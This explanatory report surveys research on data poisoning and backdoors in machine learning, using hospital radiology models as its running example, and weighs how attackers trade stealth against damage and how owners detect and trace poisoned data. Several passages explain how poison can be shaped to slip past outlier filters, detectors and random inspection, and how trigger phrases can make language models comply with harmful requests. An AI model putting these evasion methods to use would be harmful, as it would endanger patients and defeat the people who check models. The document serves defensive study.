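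Poisoning can escape a test even without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular text dataset for training language models. TechSpot reports that they used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write convincing misinformation on three medical topics. They trained models on copies of the dataset in which misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one topic. The models became more likely to repeat misinformation on that topic and also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

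The researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, and harmful answers rose by 4.8%. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, that figure comes from replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, in about 2,000 false articles. TechSpot instead reports the share of answers containing incorrect information, which was more than 7% at the same level of poisoning. A clean model also makes mistakes, so we can't tell from the 7% figure alone how many errors the poison added.

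In a study by Alber and colleagues, poisoned models matched clean ones on public benchmarks for medical language models. This is probably because benchmark scores are based on correct answers to a fixed set of questions, and a model can answer those correctly but give dangerous advice when it writes free-form answers. The researchers caught most of the harmful content by comparing the models' written answers with established medical facts.

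NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, describes the attack as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. The paper's abstract instead describes a simulated attack on a dataset, and the experiment is not evidence that anyone has corrupted those models.

### A very small number of samples

Owners of large datasets cannot have a person check every item. Goh and colleagues call it impractical and prohibitively expensive for medical experts to screen all the text that goes into a language model. Owners can inspect a random selection instead, but this will often miss the poisoned samples if there are only a few.

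Suppose that 250 of the network's million scans are poisoned and that a radiologist would recognise every one of them. If the network inspects 1,000 scans at random, the chance of finding at least one poisoned scan is 1 − 0.99975^1000, or about 22%. A 95% chance would require inspecting about 12,000 scans. If the attacker has made the poisoned scans look normal, even inspecting every scan might not reveal them.

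Poisoned scans are easier to find if the network has a reason to suspect one contributor. Suppose all 250 poisoned scans came from a hospital that sent 5,000 in total. Inspecting 100 of that hospital's scans at random would give a better than 99% chance of finding at least one poisoned scan. Records of where each scan came from would make such a search possible.

Using only a few samples also does little to hide them from a program that can search the whole dataset for a known feature. If the 250 scans all contain the same small bright square, a search for repeated patterns might find them among a million. If the attacker added scans rather than altering existing ones, the network could also detect the addition by counting, provided it knew how many scans to expect. The danger is greatest when each sample looks ordinary and a few are enough to do harm. For a large language model, a few hundred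 documents can be enough.

### Errors that resemble a known disparity

The owner may also see the errors but mistake them for a familiar disparity in care, as in Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenario. This is most likely if the attacker concentrates the errors in a group of patients for whom models and doctors already do worse.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 scans with cancer in the network's test set are mammograms of women under fifty. A clean model flags 40 of those 50 cancers and 860 of the other 950, for an overall sensitivity of 90%. A poisoned model flags only 30 of the 50 but still 860 of the others. Overall sensitivity falls only to 89%, but for the younger women it falls from 80% to 60%.

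Reporting results separately by age would reveal the low figure. The network might still accept it, because mammograms are known to be less sensitive in younger women, whose breast tissue is usually denser. Denser tissue would explain a gap between age groups but not a recent increase in that gap. The network would need the clean model's results on the same scans to see that the 60% figure was new.

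Joe and colleagues came closest to testing errors of this kind. They tried to confine their backdoor to patients who weighed more than 80 kilograms, but at first the trigger also affected lighter patients. When they added records that taught the models to ignore the trigger in lighter patients, the errors became more concentrated in the heavier group. The method was still not fully reliable, because two of the four models performed no worse than chance on the heavier patients when the aim was to make dying patients look like survivors.

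The errors in that experiment still required a trigger, so breaking down results on clean test data by weight would not have exposed them. The study also did not test whether clinicians would mistake such errors for an ordinary disparity.

If the network has no clean model for comparison, it could ask radiologists to read the 50 mammograms without the model's help. If they find 40 of the cancers, dense tissue cannot explain why the model finds only 30. That would give the network a reason to examine the training data, though it would not prove poisoning, since a model trained on too few young women could do just as badly.

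## What stealth costs the attacker

In the worked example, the attacker gained 4 units a month from stealthy poison and 10 from blatant poison. The numbers were arbitrary, but experiments support the assumption that poison usually does less damage when it is harder to detect. To do the same damage with stealthy poison, an attacker usually has to use more of it.

### Strong attacks that simple checks catch

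Researchers who design poisoning attacks often aim for the greatest possible damage. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can make an attack easier to detect. It examines an attack that Xiao and colleagues published in 2015 against LASSO, a method that fits a linear model and drops features that contribute little to its predictions. A hospital might use LASSO to decide which of a hundred blood tests to keep in a model. The attack adds records that make LASSO keep the wrong tests.

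The attack changes a record in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error. Nothing in the calculation keeps the record close to genuine data, so it tends to end up at the limit the attacker has set, where it may look nothing like a real record. Some features have a natural limit, such as the brightness of a pixel, but others, such as the number of times a word appears in an email, have no obvious maximum.

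Frederickson and colleagues produced two such records for each of three public datasets, covering spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. They mixed them with 40 genuine records and ran four standard outlier detectors, programs that score how unusual each record is. On every dataset, at least one detector gave the poisoned records the highest scores. One of the detectors only measured the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour.

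The researchers then added a penalty to the attack for straying too far from genuine data. In most cases the poisoned records no longer had the highest scores, and many scored well below genuine ones. This was a small test, and a ranking does not show which records an owner would remove. But the result suggests that the original attack was easy to catch mainly because its designers had measured success only by damage.

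Hiding the poison reduced the damage it could do. On a small artificial dataset, a single poisoned record among 50 genuine ones lowered the model's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the owner used the distance check, accuracy fell only to about 94%, so the check prevented roughly three quarters of the damage. The attacker in this test measured distance the same way as the owner. Poison got through if it was just inside the owner's limit but had no effect if it was just outside. An attacker who had to guess the limit would need to leave a margin, and would do even less damage.

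Frederickson and colleagues point out that a strict limit also has a drawback for the owner, because it will reject genuine records when the population changes. If the hospital network began to scan younger patients, for example, a strict limit might reject many of their scans as outliers.

### Putting a weight on stealth

A fixed distance limit gives the attacker only one way to be careful. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use a more flexible formula, in which the attacker decides how much damage to give up for a given reduction in risk. The attacker chooses the poisoned records that maximise

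α × L − (1 − α) × R

L is the model's average squared error on clean records after the owner trains it on the poisoned dataset, and R is the risk of detection. The weight α ranges from 0, for an attacker who cares only about staying hidden, to 1, for one who cares only about damage. The calculation is difficult because every change to a poisoned record changes the trained model, and therefore L.

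Many defences for this kind of model reject records that the model predicts badly. The researchers therefore based the risk R on how far the poisoned records lie from the line that fits the clean data. For a single record at a vertical distance r from that line, R is proportional to (r² − σ²)², where σ is the typical distance of a clean record. The risk is zero when the poisoned record is as far from the line as a typical clean one, and climbs steeply beyond that. It also rises a little for records closer to the line, which discourages the attacker from placing poisoned records on the line itself, where they would do no harm.

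An invented example shows the effect of α. A hospital predicts how many days patients will stay from a score for how ill they are. On a chart of days against score, clean records scatter around a rising line, typically one day above or below it. An attacker controls 20% of the records, spread evenly across the scores, and can exaggerate a stay by up to five days. Training then raises the whole line by 20% of the poisoned records' height above it.

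Dividing damage and risk each by its largest possible value makes them comparable. The added error becomes r²/25 and the risk becomes (r² − 1)²/576. The attacker's best height then satisfies r² = 1 + 11.52 × α/(1 − α), up to the maximum of five days.

| α | Height of the poison above the line | Rise in the predicted stay | Clean records at least that far from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 1 day | fewer than 1 in a million |
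| 0.3 | 2.4 days | 0.5 days | about 1 in 70 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 days | 0.3 days | about 1 in 8 |

The last column assumes that clean records follow a normal distribution. At α = 1, the poisoned records form a visibly separate band above the clean ones on a chart. At α = 0.3, they lie at the upper edge of the clean records, and at α = 0.1, they look like ordinary patients who went home a little late. The most cautious attacker gives up 70% of the effect on predictions.

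The attacker could recover the loss by poisoning more records. Raising predictions by a full day would require poisoning 41% of the dataset with poison at 2.4 days, or 66% with poison at 1.5 days. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that using more poison with smaller changes is often worthwhile for attackers. Their argument concerns data from sensors that share a manufacturer and therefore a security flaw, so that taking over a thousand requires little more effort than taking over ten. A radiology technician who can alter scans at only one hospital does not have that option.

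Dividing by the largest value also matters in the real calculation. When the researchers left this step out of an artificial example, the risk term dominated the damage term, and the poison jumped from far outside the clean data at α = 1 to well inside it at α = 0.6. With the division, the poison moved inwards gradually.

### When filtering makes the model worse

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on four public datasets, on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use. The heart disease training set had 1,599 records, and the others had between 253 and 9,868. The researchers replaced up to 45% of the clean records with poisoned ones and averaged the results over ten random data splits. They attacked linear models on all four datasets and small neural networks on the loan and heart disease data. The attacker knew the training data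 and the type of model but not which defence the owner would use.

The first three defences tested were TRIM, SEVER and Huber regression. TRIM looks for the subset of records that a model can fit best and trains only on those. SEVER removes records that have an unusually large influence on the model during training. Huber regression keeps every record but gives less influence to those with large errors. Each defence's score is how much it reduced the model's error compared with using no defence, so a negative score means that the defence increased the error.

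Without any defence, stealthier poison did less damage, as expected. But when α was 0.1, most of the defences had negative scores. Some did badly even when α was 1, and helped only if the poison made up a small share of the data, for example less than 15%. The defences generally did even worse on the neural networks.

A filter that removes badly fitting records does harm when the poison fits well. In one artificial example, TRIM rejected several genuine records and none of the poisoned ones. In the length-of-stay example, TRIM might discard real patients with unusual stays and keep invented ones with plausible stays. Discarding genuine records also raises the proportion of poison. If 20% of a dataset is poison and a filter removes 40% of the records, all of them genuine, a third of what remains is poison.

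The researchers set the filters to reject 40% of the records however much poison there was, because they were testing attacks that poisoned up to 45% of the data. With 5% poison, a filter that caught every poisoned record would still discard 35 genuine records for every 100 records in the dataset. This setting probably explains part of the harm, especially for the stealthiest poison, which did so little damage that removing it gained little. An owner who removed fewer records might have done better. The experiments are good evidence that filtering can do harm, but they do not show that owners should stop filtering.

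In another artificial example, TRIM began to fail once poison exceeded about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of poisoned records. They think the poisoned records had by then pulled the line so far towards themselves that they fitted it better than the clean ones did.

Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a linear model that estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and rejects records that fall outside a band around the prediction. When poisoned and clean records conflict, the estimated uncertainty rises and the band widens, so more of the genuine records stay inside it. The owner does not need an estimate of how much poison there is or a set of records known to be clean.

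BayesClean was about as good as the other defences when there was little poison, and better than most of them when poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, including when the poison was stealthy. DUTI, a rival defence, also did well on most datasets, but it needs some trusted records to start from. BayesClean's advantage is therefore clearest when an attacker controls a large part of the data. That could happen if one hospital supplied a quarter of the network's records, but 250 bad scans in a million is a far smaller share. The evaluation also did not include an attacker who designed the poison specifically to get past BayesClean.

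### Hiding a backdoor by using fewer samples

An attacker who plants a backdoor can hide it by poisoning fewer samples, but the trigger then works less reliably. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images of aeroplanes, animals and other objects. Their trigger was a patch covering less than 1% of the image, and the poisoned images had false labels. They trained clean and poisoned copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, then tried to tell them apart.

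The detector examines the finished model without using the training images. It makes a repaired copy of the model using a few images that the owner trusts. It then searches for a pattern that changes the suspect model's answers without changing the repaired copy's. If such a pattern exists, the suspect model probably has a backdoor.

With five poisoned images, the attack success rate was 0.69 and detectability was 0.56, meaning the detector would rate a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one only 56% of the time, little better than chance. With 20 poisoned images, the success rate rose to 0.99 and detectability to 0.80, so the detector would still misrank one pair in five. Beyond that point, the success rate could hardly rise further, and adding more poison made little difference to detectability.

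Five images out of 50,000 is a tiny share, so these results are hardly reassuring for the owner. But a backdoor that fails three times in ten may be of little use to an attacker, who has to trigger it at the right moment. Lukas and Kerschbaum add that a backdoor planted with few samples is easier to remove, even if the owner has not detected it.

Keeping the labels correct required far more poisoned images. A clean-label attack with the same patch needed 750, which is 150 times as many as the attack with false labels. Its success rate was slightly lower, at 0.60, and the model was easier to recognise as poisoned, with a detectability of 0.81. Keeping the labels correct to get past a radiologist who checks them may therefore make the attack easier to detect with a program that tests the model.

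Detectability was also worse for the attacker on ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger images. With 100 poisoned images, detectability was 0.57, about the same as with five images on CIFAR-10, but the success rate was only 0.03. With 4,000 images, the success rate was 0.93 and detectability 0.96. These figures are less certain. Training on ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained only three models for each setting and poisoned existing models through further training instead of starting from scratch.

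Stealthier attacks tended to succeed less often in these experiments, but there were exceptions. One clean-label attack on ImageNet, whose trigger the attacker had calculated to mislead image classifiers, succeeded 46% of the time with a detectability of only 0.55. How much success an attacker must give up for stealth also depends on which detector the owner uses. An older detector, Neural Cleanse, did worse at every level of poisoning because it often found patterns that would fool a clean model too. On CIFAR-10, one pattern it found looked like an aeroplane, so the model classified it as one. Against an owner who used only Neural Cleanse, attackers could have used more poison at the same risk of detection.

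### Whether stealth is getting cheaper

Researchers used to assume that attackers would have to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. One earlier study of language models poisoned 0.1% of the training data. Larger models learn from more data, so under this assumption attackers would have to plant more documents as models grew, and that many would be hard to hide.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption was wrong for the attacks tested. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Some of the training documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

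The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

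The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They considered a rise of 50 noticeable damage. In models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, but the models wrote normally without it.

Random inspection becomes less useful as datasets grow if the attacker still needs only 250 documents. When the clean data grows twentyfold, the owner must read twenty times as many documents for the same chance of finding a poisoned one. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether anyone could find the poison. Their poisoned documents break off into random words, so an ordinary filter for badly written text might remove them. The study shows that the number of documents need not grow with the model, but not that 250 would be enough if each one also had to look convincing. The clean-label images in *Pick your Poison*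 suggest that this requirement can make an attack harder.

In experiments on image models, Lukas and Kerschbaum found that attacks on larger models and datasets were easier to detect. This does not contradict the finding that a backdoor may need no more samples in a large model than in a small one, because the experiments used different models, triggers and training methods. Such a backdoor might still be easier to find in the large model if the owner had a suitable detector.

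Souly and colleagues describe the backdoors they studied as a "narrow subset", though they tested other behaviours besides gibberish. In smaller experiments, a trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In others, they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger made the model comply with such requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their percentage, even when the researchers increased the clean examples at that stage from 1,000 to 100,000.

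The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls the tested behaviours "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also doubts that the number of documents was the attacker's main problem. It is harder to get a chosen page into a company's training data, and an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

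### From gibberish to missed cancers

The insider in Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenario also uses about 250 samples, in this case scans. None of the models in the language model study was clinical, so applying its result to medicine, including to this scenario, is an inference, and it is weaker for some attacks than for others.

Adding clean text is least likely to dilute the poison when a backdoor has a rare trigger. If no clean document contains the trigger phrase, the model can't learn from clean documents what should follow it, so adding more of them does little. A hospital's language model could be vulnerable in the same way to a phrase that never appears in genuine notes. The experiments on later-stage training are relevant to hospitals because they are more likely to adapt an existing model than to train one from scratch.

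The case is different when the attacker wants a model to miss early lung cancers in one group of patients. The archive may hold thousands of correctly labelled scans from that group, each of which teaches the model the opposite of what the attacker wants. The number of poisoned scans needed would then probably grow with the number of clean scans from that group. The Nightshade paper makes a similar argument about image generators. A group with few scans would therefore be easier to target, however large the hospital network's whole archive was.

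The closest medical evidence is Alber and colleagues' vaccine simulation, which involved no trigger. It used roughly 2,000 false articles, eight times as many documents as the gibberish experiments needed, and its effect appears much weaker. The two studies measured such different things that this comparison is only a rough guide. The false articles were also far more convincing than random words. An attacker who wants a medical model to give subtly bad advice may still need many convincing documents.

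### What theory says about perfect stealth

Each of these detectors relies on an assumption about the poison. The distance check relies on poisoned records lying far from genuine ones, TRIM on the model fitting them badly, and the detector in *Pick your Poison* on a single pattern setting off the backdoor. An attacker can evade any of them by learning its assumption and designing poison that violates it, but that poison usually does less damage.

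Owners cannot avoid making an assumption of this kind, because Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker who only supplies data can plant a backdoor that looks exactly like a natural feature of the data, such as the cancer centre's scanner mark. More computing power would not help the owner, since the data would be identical whether the feature was planted or natural.

Detection can still work in practice, because owners know things about their data. A radiologist knows that a bright square in the corner of a scan has nothing to do with cancer. Khaddaj and colleagues then assumed that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, and built a detector that works when this is true. An attacker could respond with a weaker trigger, but it would probably work less often.

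Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), but about a different attacker, a dishonest trainer such as a company that a hospital pays to build a model. As Lukas and Kerschbaum put it, an attacker who controls the model's parameters can plant provably undetectable backdoors. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

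One backdoor construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a computer check who sent a message. Only inputs that carry a valid hidden signature trigger the backdoor, and nobody without the secret key can forge one. Someone who can only query the model has practically no chance of finding an input on which it differs from an honest one. Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the model's parameters and its training data, but it covers only particular, fairly simple ways of training a model. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure with clean data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers.

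A technician who can only add scans to an archive cannot use either construction. Lukas and Kerschbaum found a similar gap between the two kinds of attacker in their experiments. When they controlled the training, they could confine a backdoor to a small part of the model's parameters. The backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after they tried to repair the model, and its detectability was no higher than 0.66. No attack they tested that used only poisoned data was both as hard to detect and as hard to remove.

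A hospital network that trains its own model can expect a data contributor who hides an attack to do less damage or need more poisoned samples. A hospital that buys a finished model can't assume the seller faces the same tradeoff. Inspecting the model may not be enough, so the hospital would need evidence of how the seller trained it.

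## How owners come to suspect poisoning and trace it

A model owner usually starts with a sign that something is wrong with the data or the model, rather than proof of an attack. Nearly every such sign can also have an innocent cause, so the owner must judge whether poisoning is likely and, if so, find which records caused the errors.

### Odd records and falling accuracy

The earliest sign may be a record that does not fit the rest. Hospitals already check the quality of their data, but Abtahi and colleagues argue that these checks are meant to catch wrong labels and technical faults, and miss carefully made poisoned data.

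Abtahi and colleagues suggest designing models whose output is easier to check. One example is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and 8 measurements. If poisoning moved one of those points to an anatomically impossible place, a simple rule would catch it. The rule would miss poisoning that moved the points by a plausible distance. They argue for this approach but don't report a test of it.

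In 2015, Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues proposed that owners instead track several measures of a model's accuracy and look for deviations. For example, the hospital network might retrain its cancer model every month and score each version on the same trusted scans. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 85% in June, the network would first suspect the scans that had arrived since the previous retraining.

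Checking for sudden drops in sensitivity works against indiscriminate poisoning, but a patient attacker could evade it. If the network reacts only when sensitivity drops by a full point in one month, an attacker could lower it by half a point a month, or six points in a year, without setting off the alarm. The network could catch this by also comparing each version of the model with the first one it trusted.

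Comparing two versions of the model scan by scan would help detect targeted poisoning. For example, if the new version misses five more cancers, all in women under fifty, the network should look more closely.

### Unusual internal representations

Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. A healthy scan and a poisoned scan may both carry the label "clear", but the model learns to classify the poisoned one as clear because of the trigger. The two scans may therefore have different activations, and two well-known detection methods look for this difference.

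The first, spectral signatures, takes all the training images with one label and subtracts their average activations from each image's own. It then finds the direction v in which the images vary most. If aᵢ is what remains of image i's activations after the subtraction, the image's score is

(aᵢ · v)²

A high score means that the image lies far from the average in that direction, which makes it suspicious.

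Activation clustering splits the images that share a label into two groups by their activations and treats the smaller group as suspect. It always produces two groups, even when every image is clean, so the owner needs a rule for when to ignore the smaller one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) ignored the smaller group if it held more than 35% of the images with that label.

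Tamang tested both methods on 4,708 chest X-rays and on the 50,000 everyday images in CIFAR-10. He poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of each dataset by adding a small white square to the images and changing their labels. For the X-rays, he relabelled pneumonia as normal. He also combined the methods by averaging each image's spectral rank with its clustering score, which was 1 if clustering flagged the image and 0 if not. The table gives averages over five training runs. Detectability here is the chance that a method ranks a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one.

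| Dataset and share poisoned | Poison among images with the target label | Detectability, spectral | Poisoned images caught by clustering | Detectability, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 0.99 | 99.6% | 1.00 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.94 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.89 | 99.5% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.93 | 91.6% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.81 | 96.0% | 0.96 |
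| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0% | 0.55 |

Clustering worked almost perfectly on the X-rays, but on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison it flagged nothing, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of the images with the trigger. The 35% rule probably explains this. If a label starts with a share q of the dataset and the attacker moves a share p into it, poison makes up p/(q + p) of the images with that label. Each CIFAR-10 label starts with 10% of the images, so 10% poison makes up half of the target label, and under the rule the owner ignores a group that large. By this formula, poison above about 5.4% of the dataset would have crossed the limit. Tamang considers the explanation consistent with the results but did not confirm it.

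He has no explanation for why spectral signatures failed in the same test, but the way the score works suggests one. When poison is a small part of a label, the average lies close to the clean images and far from the poisoned ones. When poison makes up half, the average lies midway between the two groups, so both are equally far away, and squaring the distance removes the information about which side an image is on. The method's results at the other poisoning levels fit this explanation, since they generally worsen as the poisoned share of the label rises.

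The attack that defeated both methods doubled the number of images with the target label from 5,000 to 10,000, so an owner could have caught it by counting labels. Small attacks are more worrying, and even the smallest share that Tamang tested, 1%, is forty times the 0.025% in Abtahi and colleagues' radiology scenario. The X-rays were also only 28 pixels wide, the trigger was a plain white square, and none of the attacks tried to evade detection. The study is a single-author preprint, so its near-perfect results on X-rays are promising but don't show that a hospital could rely on these methods.

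### How many alarms are false

Tamang also ran the clustering method on clean data. It flagged none of the X-rays, but in two of the five CIFAR-10 runs it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images, about 3% of the dataset each time. He could not explain why those two runs differed from the other three. When poison is rare, even a lower false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

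Suppose an archive holds 100,000 records, 100 of them poisoned. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged records (4.3%) are poisoned, and the filter misses another 10 poisoned records. For half the flagged records to be poisoned, the filter would have to flag fewer than one clean record in a thousand.

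The filter is still useful for deciding where to look, because a flagged record is 43 times as likely to be poisoned as one chosen at random. But the number of flags is a poor indicator of whether there has been an attack. The filter would flag about 2,000 records in a clean archive, or 2,100 if its actual false alarm rate were 2.1% instead of 2%.

The owner could treat a record as suspect only if two filters flag it. If the second filter were as good as the first and made unrelated mistakes, both would flag 81 poisoned records and about 40 clean ones. Two thirds of the flags would be correct, but the owner would miss 19 poisoned records instead of 10. Real filters may do worse. In one of Tamang's X-ray runs, clustering alone caught every poisoned image without a false alarm, and requiring spectral signatures to flag the image too reduced the share caught to 62%.

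### Signs from the clinic

The network can compare a deployed model's answers with those of other models. Abtahi and colleagues propose a scheme called MEDLEY, which in radiology would run earlier versions of the model and other vendors' models on the same scans. Even in expert panels, radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, so a single disagreement between models is weak evidence of poisoning. The network would record how often the models normally disagree and look for an increase concentrated in one group of patients.

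Such a rise can also happen by chance. Suppose two models normally disagree on 4% of scans. If women under fifty have 200 mammograms in a month, the models would normally disagree on 8 of them. The chance of 16 or more disagreements in a month is about 0.7%, but a network that watches 20 groups of that size should expect one or two false alarms a year.

The comparison also needs at least one model unaffected by the poison. An earlier version trained on the same poisoned scans could make the same errors. A backdoor may also cause no disagreement until somebody uses the trigger. Abtahi and colleagues describe the scheme as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost or whether clinics could run it.

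Clinicians may notice a fault that none of these measures covers. Abtahi and colleagues recommend training clinicians to recognise errors that recur in one kind of patient. One hospital may see too few cases to recognise the pattern, especially if a vendor has sold the same poisoned model to many hospitals. Someone would then have to collect and compare reports from different hospitals.

Outcome reviews compare the model's answers with what later happened to the patients. They can uncover cancers that both the model and the radiologist missed, but they take time. Abtahi and colleagues cite organ transplants as an extreme case. The United States performs only about 40,000 a year, so a bias against one group of patients might take years to show up clearly in survival figures.

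### Ruling out innocent causes

Labelling mistakes can look like poisoning. Careless mistakes tend to go in both directions, with some healthy scans labelled "suspicious" and some cancers labelled "clear". An attacker has a purpose, so the mislabelled scans may all have the label "clear", come from similar patients or contain the same mark. But a badly configured program at one hospital could produce equally one-sided mistakes. Logs showing that someone changed the labels after a radiologist had approved them would be better evidence of an attack.

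A change in the patient population can also make a model less accurate. The network can test for this by running the old and new versions on the same recent scans. If both do badly, the patients or the scanners have probably changed. If only the new version does badly, its training is probably at fault, though not necessarily because of sabotage. Abtahi and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for MEDLEY. If models of different designs agree with one another but not with their older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one vendor's model disagrees with all the others, that model is suspect.

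Existing health disparities are harder to rule out because a model can learn them from accurate records. Abtahi and colleagues cite a race-adjusted formula for kidney function that delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until its removal in 2022. A model trained on records from those years could learn the same bias without any attacker. A gap between groups is therefore weak evidence of poisoning on its own. As in the mammogram example, the network would have to compare the model with a clean one or with radiologists working unaided.

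These comparisons often fit more than one explanation. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that a planted feature can be identical to a natural one, so the data may not reveal which explanation is right. Experiments may not help either. A hospital that suspects its transplant model of bias cannot deliberately allocate organs badly to see what happens. It can run the model on past cases, but it will not learn what would have happened to patients who never received an organ. If the hospital bought the model, its contract may prevent a close inspection, and Abtahi and colleagues point out that the vendor has legal and reputational reasons to deny a problem.

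### How long detection takes

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detecting poisoning commonly takes 6 to 12 months and may take years where data are spread across institutions or privacy rules limit access. The estimate is their judgement about eight hypothetical scenarios, not a measurement.

| Hypothetical target | Estimated time to detection | Confidence in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Operating room scheduling | 3–6 months | Medium |
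| Pneumonia model | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model for clinical decisions | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained jointly by several hospitals | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Medical model poisoned at its vendor | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Triage in a crisis | More than 1 year | Low |
| Patient records, through fake patients | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ transplant allocation | 3–5 years | Low |

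The headline range of 6 to 12 months is on the low side even by the paper's own estimates. Only two of the eight scenarios match it, while five exceed a year. The paper elsewhere gives 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that pass standard validation and, in its conclusion, states that detection often takes 12 to 24 months or more.

The delay depends partly on how many cases the network sees and how soon it learns the true diagnoses. Suppose it sees ten cancers a month in women under fifty, and poisoning lowers the model's sensitivity for them from 80% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of recognising the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the network would need results for roughly 35 cancers, or three to four months of cases. If it takes another year to learn which cancers the model missed, the total delay is about 15 months. With a pneumonia model, the network could recognise the same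 drop within a few months, because the true diagnosis usually becomes clear much sooner.

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law slows detection. Their main example is the scheme in which hundreds of people pose as patients. Each visit looks genuine on its own, so a hospital would have to compare many patients' records to see that their stories follow a script. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the European Union's data protection law, GDPR, both restrict such comparisons. According to Abtahi and colleagues, most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. The researchers add that a hospital needs evidence to justify the analysis but can get that evidence only by doing the analysis.

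They then qualify the argument considerably, calling the difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers" and adding that their reading is not legal advice. Both laws allow hospitals to process data for health care operations and legitimate security interests, so a hospital could set up a formal monitoring programme and document its reasons. Privacy law may therefore help explain why hospitals rarely make such checks, but it doesn't seem to rule them out. They also mention laws against discrimination, which limit a hospital's freedom to turn away patients whose visits look suspicious. That concern seems less serious if the hospital treats everyone and only leaves doubtful records out of the training data.

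### Tracing an error to its source

An owner who finds an error that may come from poisoning can trace the error's source with a tool such as *Poison Forensics*, from Shan and colleagues, which starts from a single input and the model's wrong answer to it.

Testing training samples one at a time does not work well, because poisoned samples usually have an effect only as a group. Removing one of 250 poisoned scans might change nothing. The tool therefore removes large groups of clean samples until only the poisoned ones remain.

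1. The network supplies a scan of a cancer that the model called "clear", together with the model and all its training data.
2. For each training scan, the tool estimates how the model's parameters would change if the model forgot that scan.
3. It sorts the scans into two clusters according to these estimated changes, so that scans with similar effects on the model end up together.
4. It makes a copy of the model forget one cluster, by training the copy to give every possible answer equal probability on those scans while still answering correctly on the rest.
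5. It shows the copy the missed cancer. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model, the forgotten cluster was not responsible, and the tool sets it aside.
6. It divides the remaining scans again and repeats the process until it can set nothing more aside. The scans that are left are the suspects.

The fifth step works because innocent samples teach the model the right answer, so forgetting them strengthens the wrong one. In one experiment with a backdoor in CIFAR-10, the original model gave the wrong answer a probability of about 91%. That probability rose to about 98% after the model forgot an innocent cluster and fell to about 0.1% after it forgot a poisoned one.

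Shan and colleagues tested the tool on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 errors for each. It did worst on a clean-label attack, whose samples were harder to separate from clean ones. In that test, 98.4% of the samples it identified were poisoned (its precision), and it found 96.8% of all the poisoned samples (its recall). It needed about eleven rounds for that attack, compared with about three for a backdoor with false labels in the same dataset. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a single machine, depending on the dataset.

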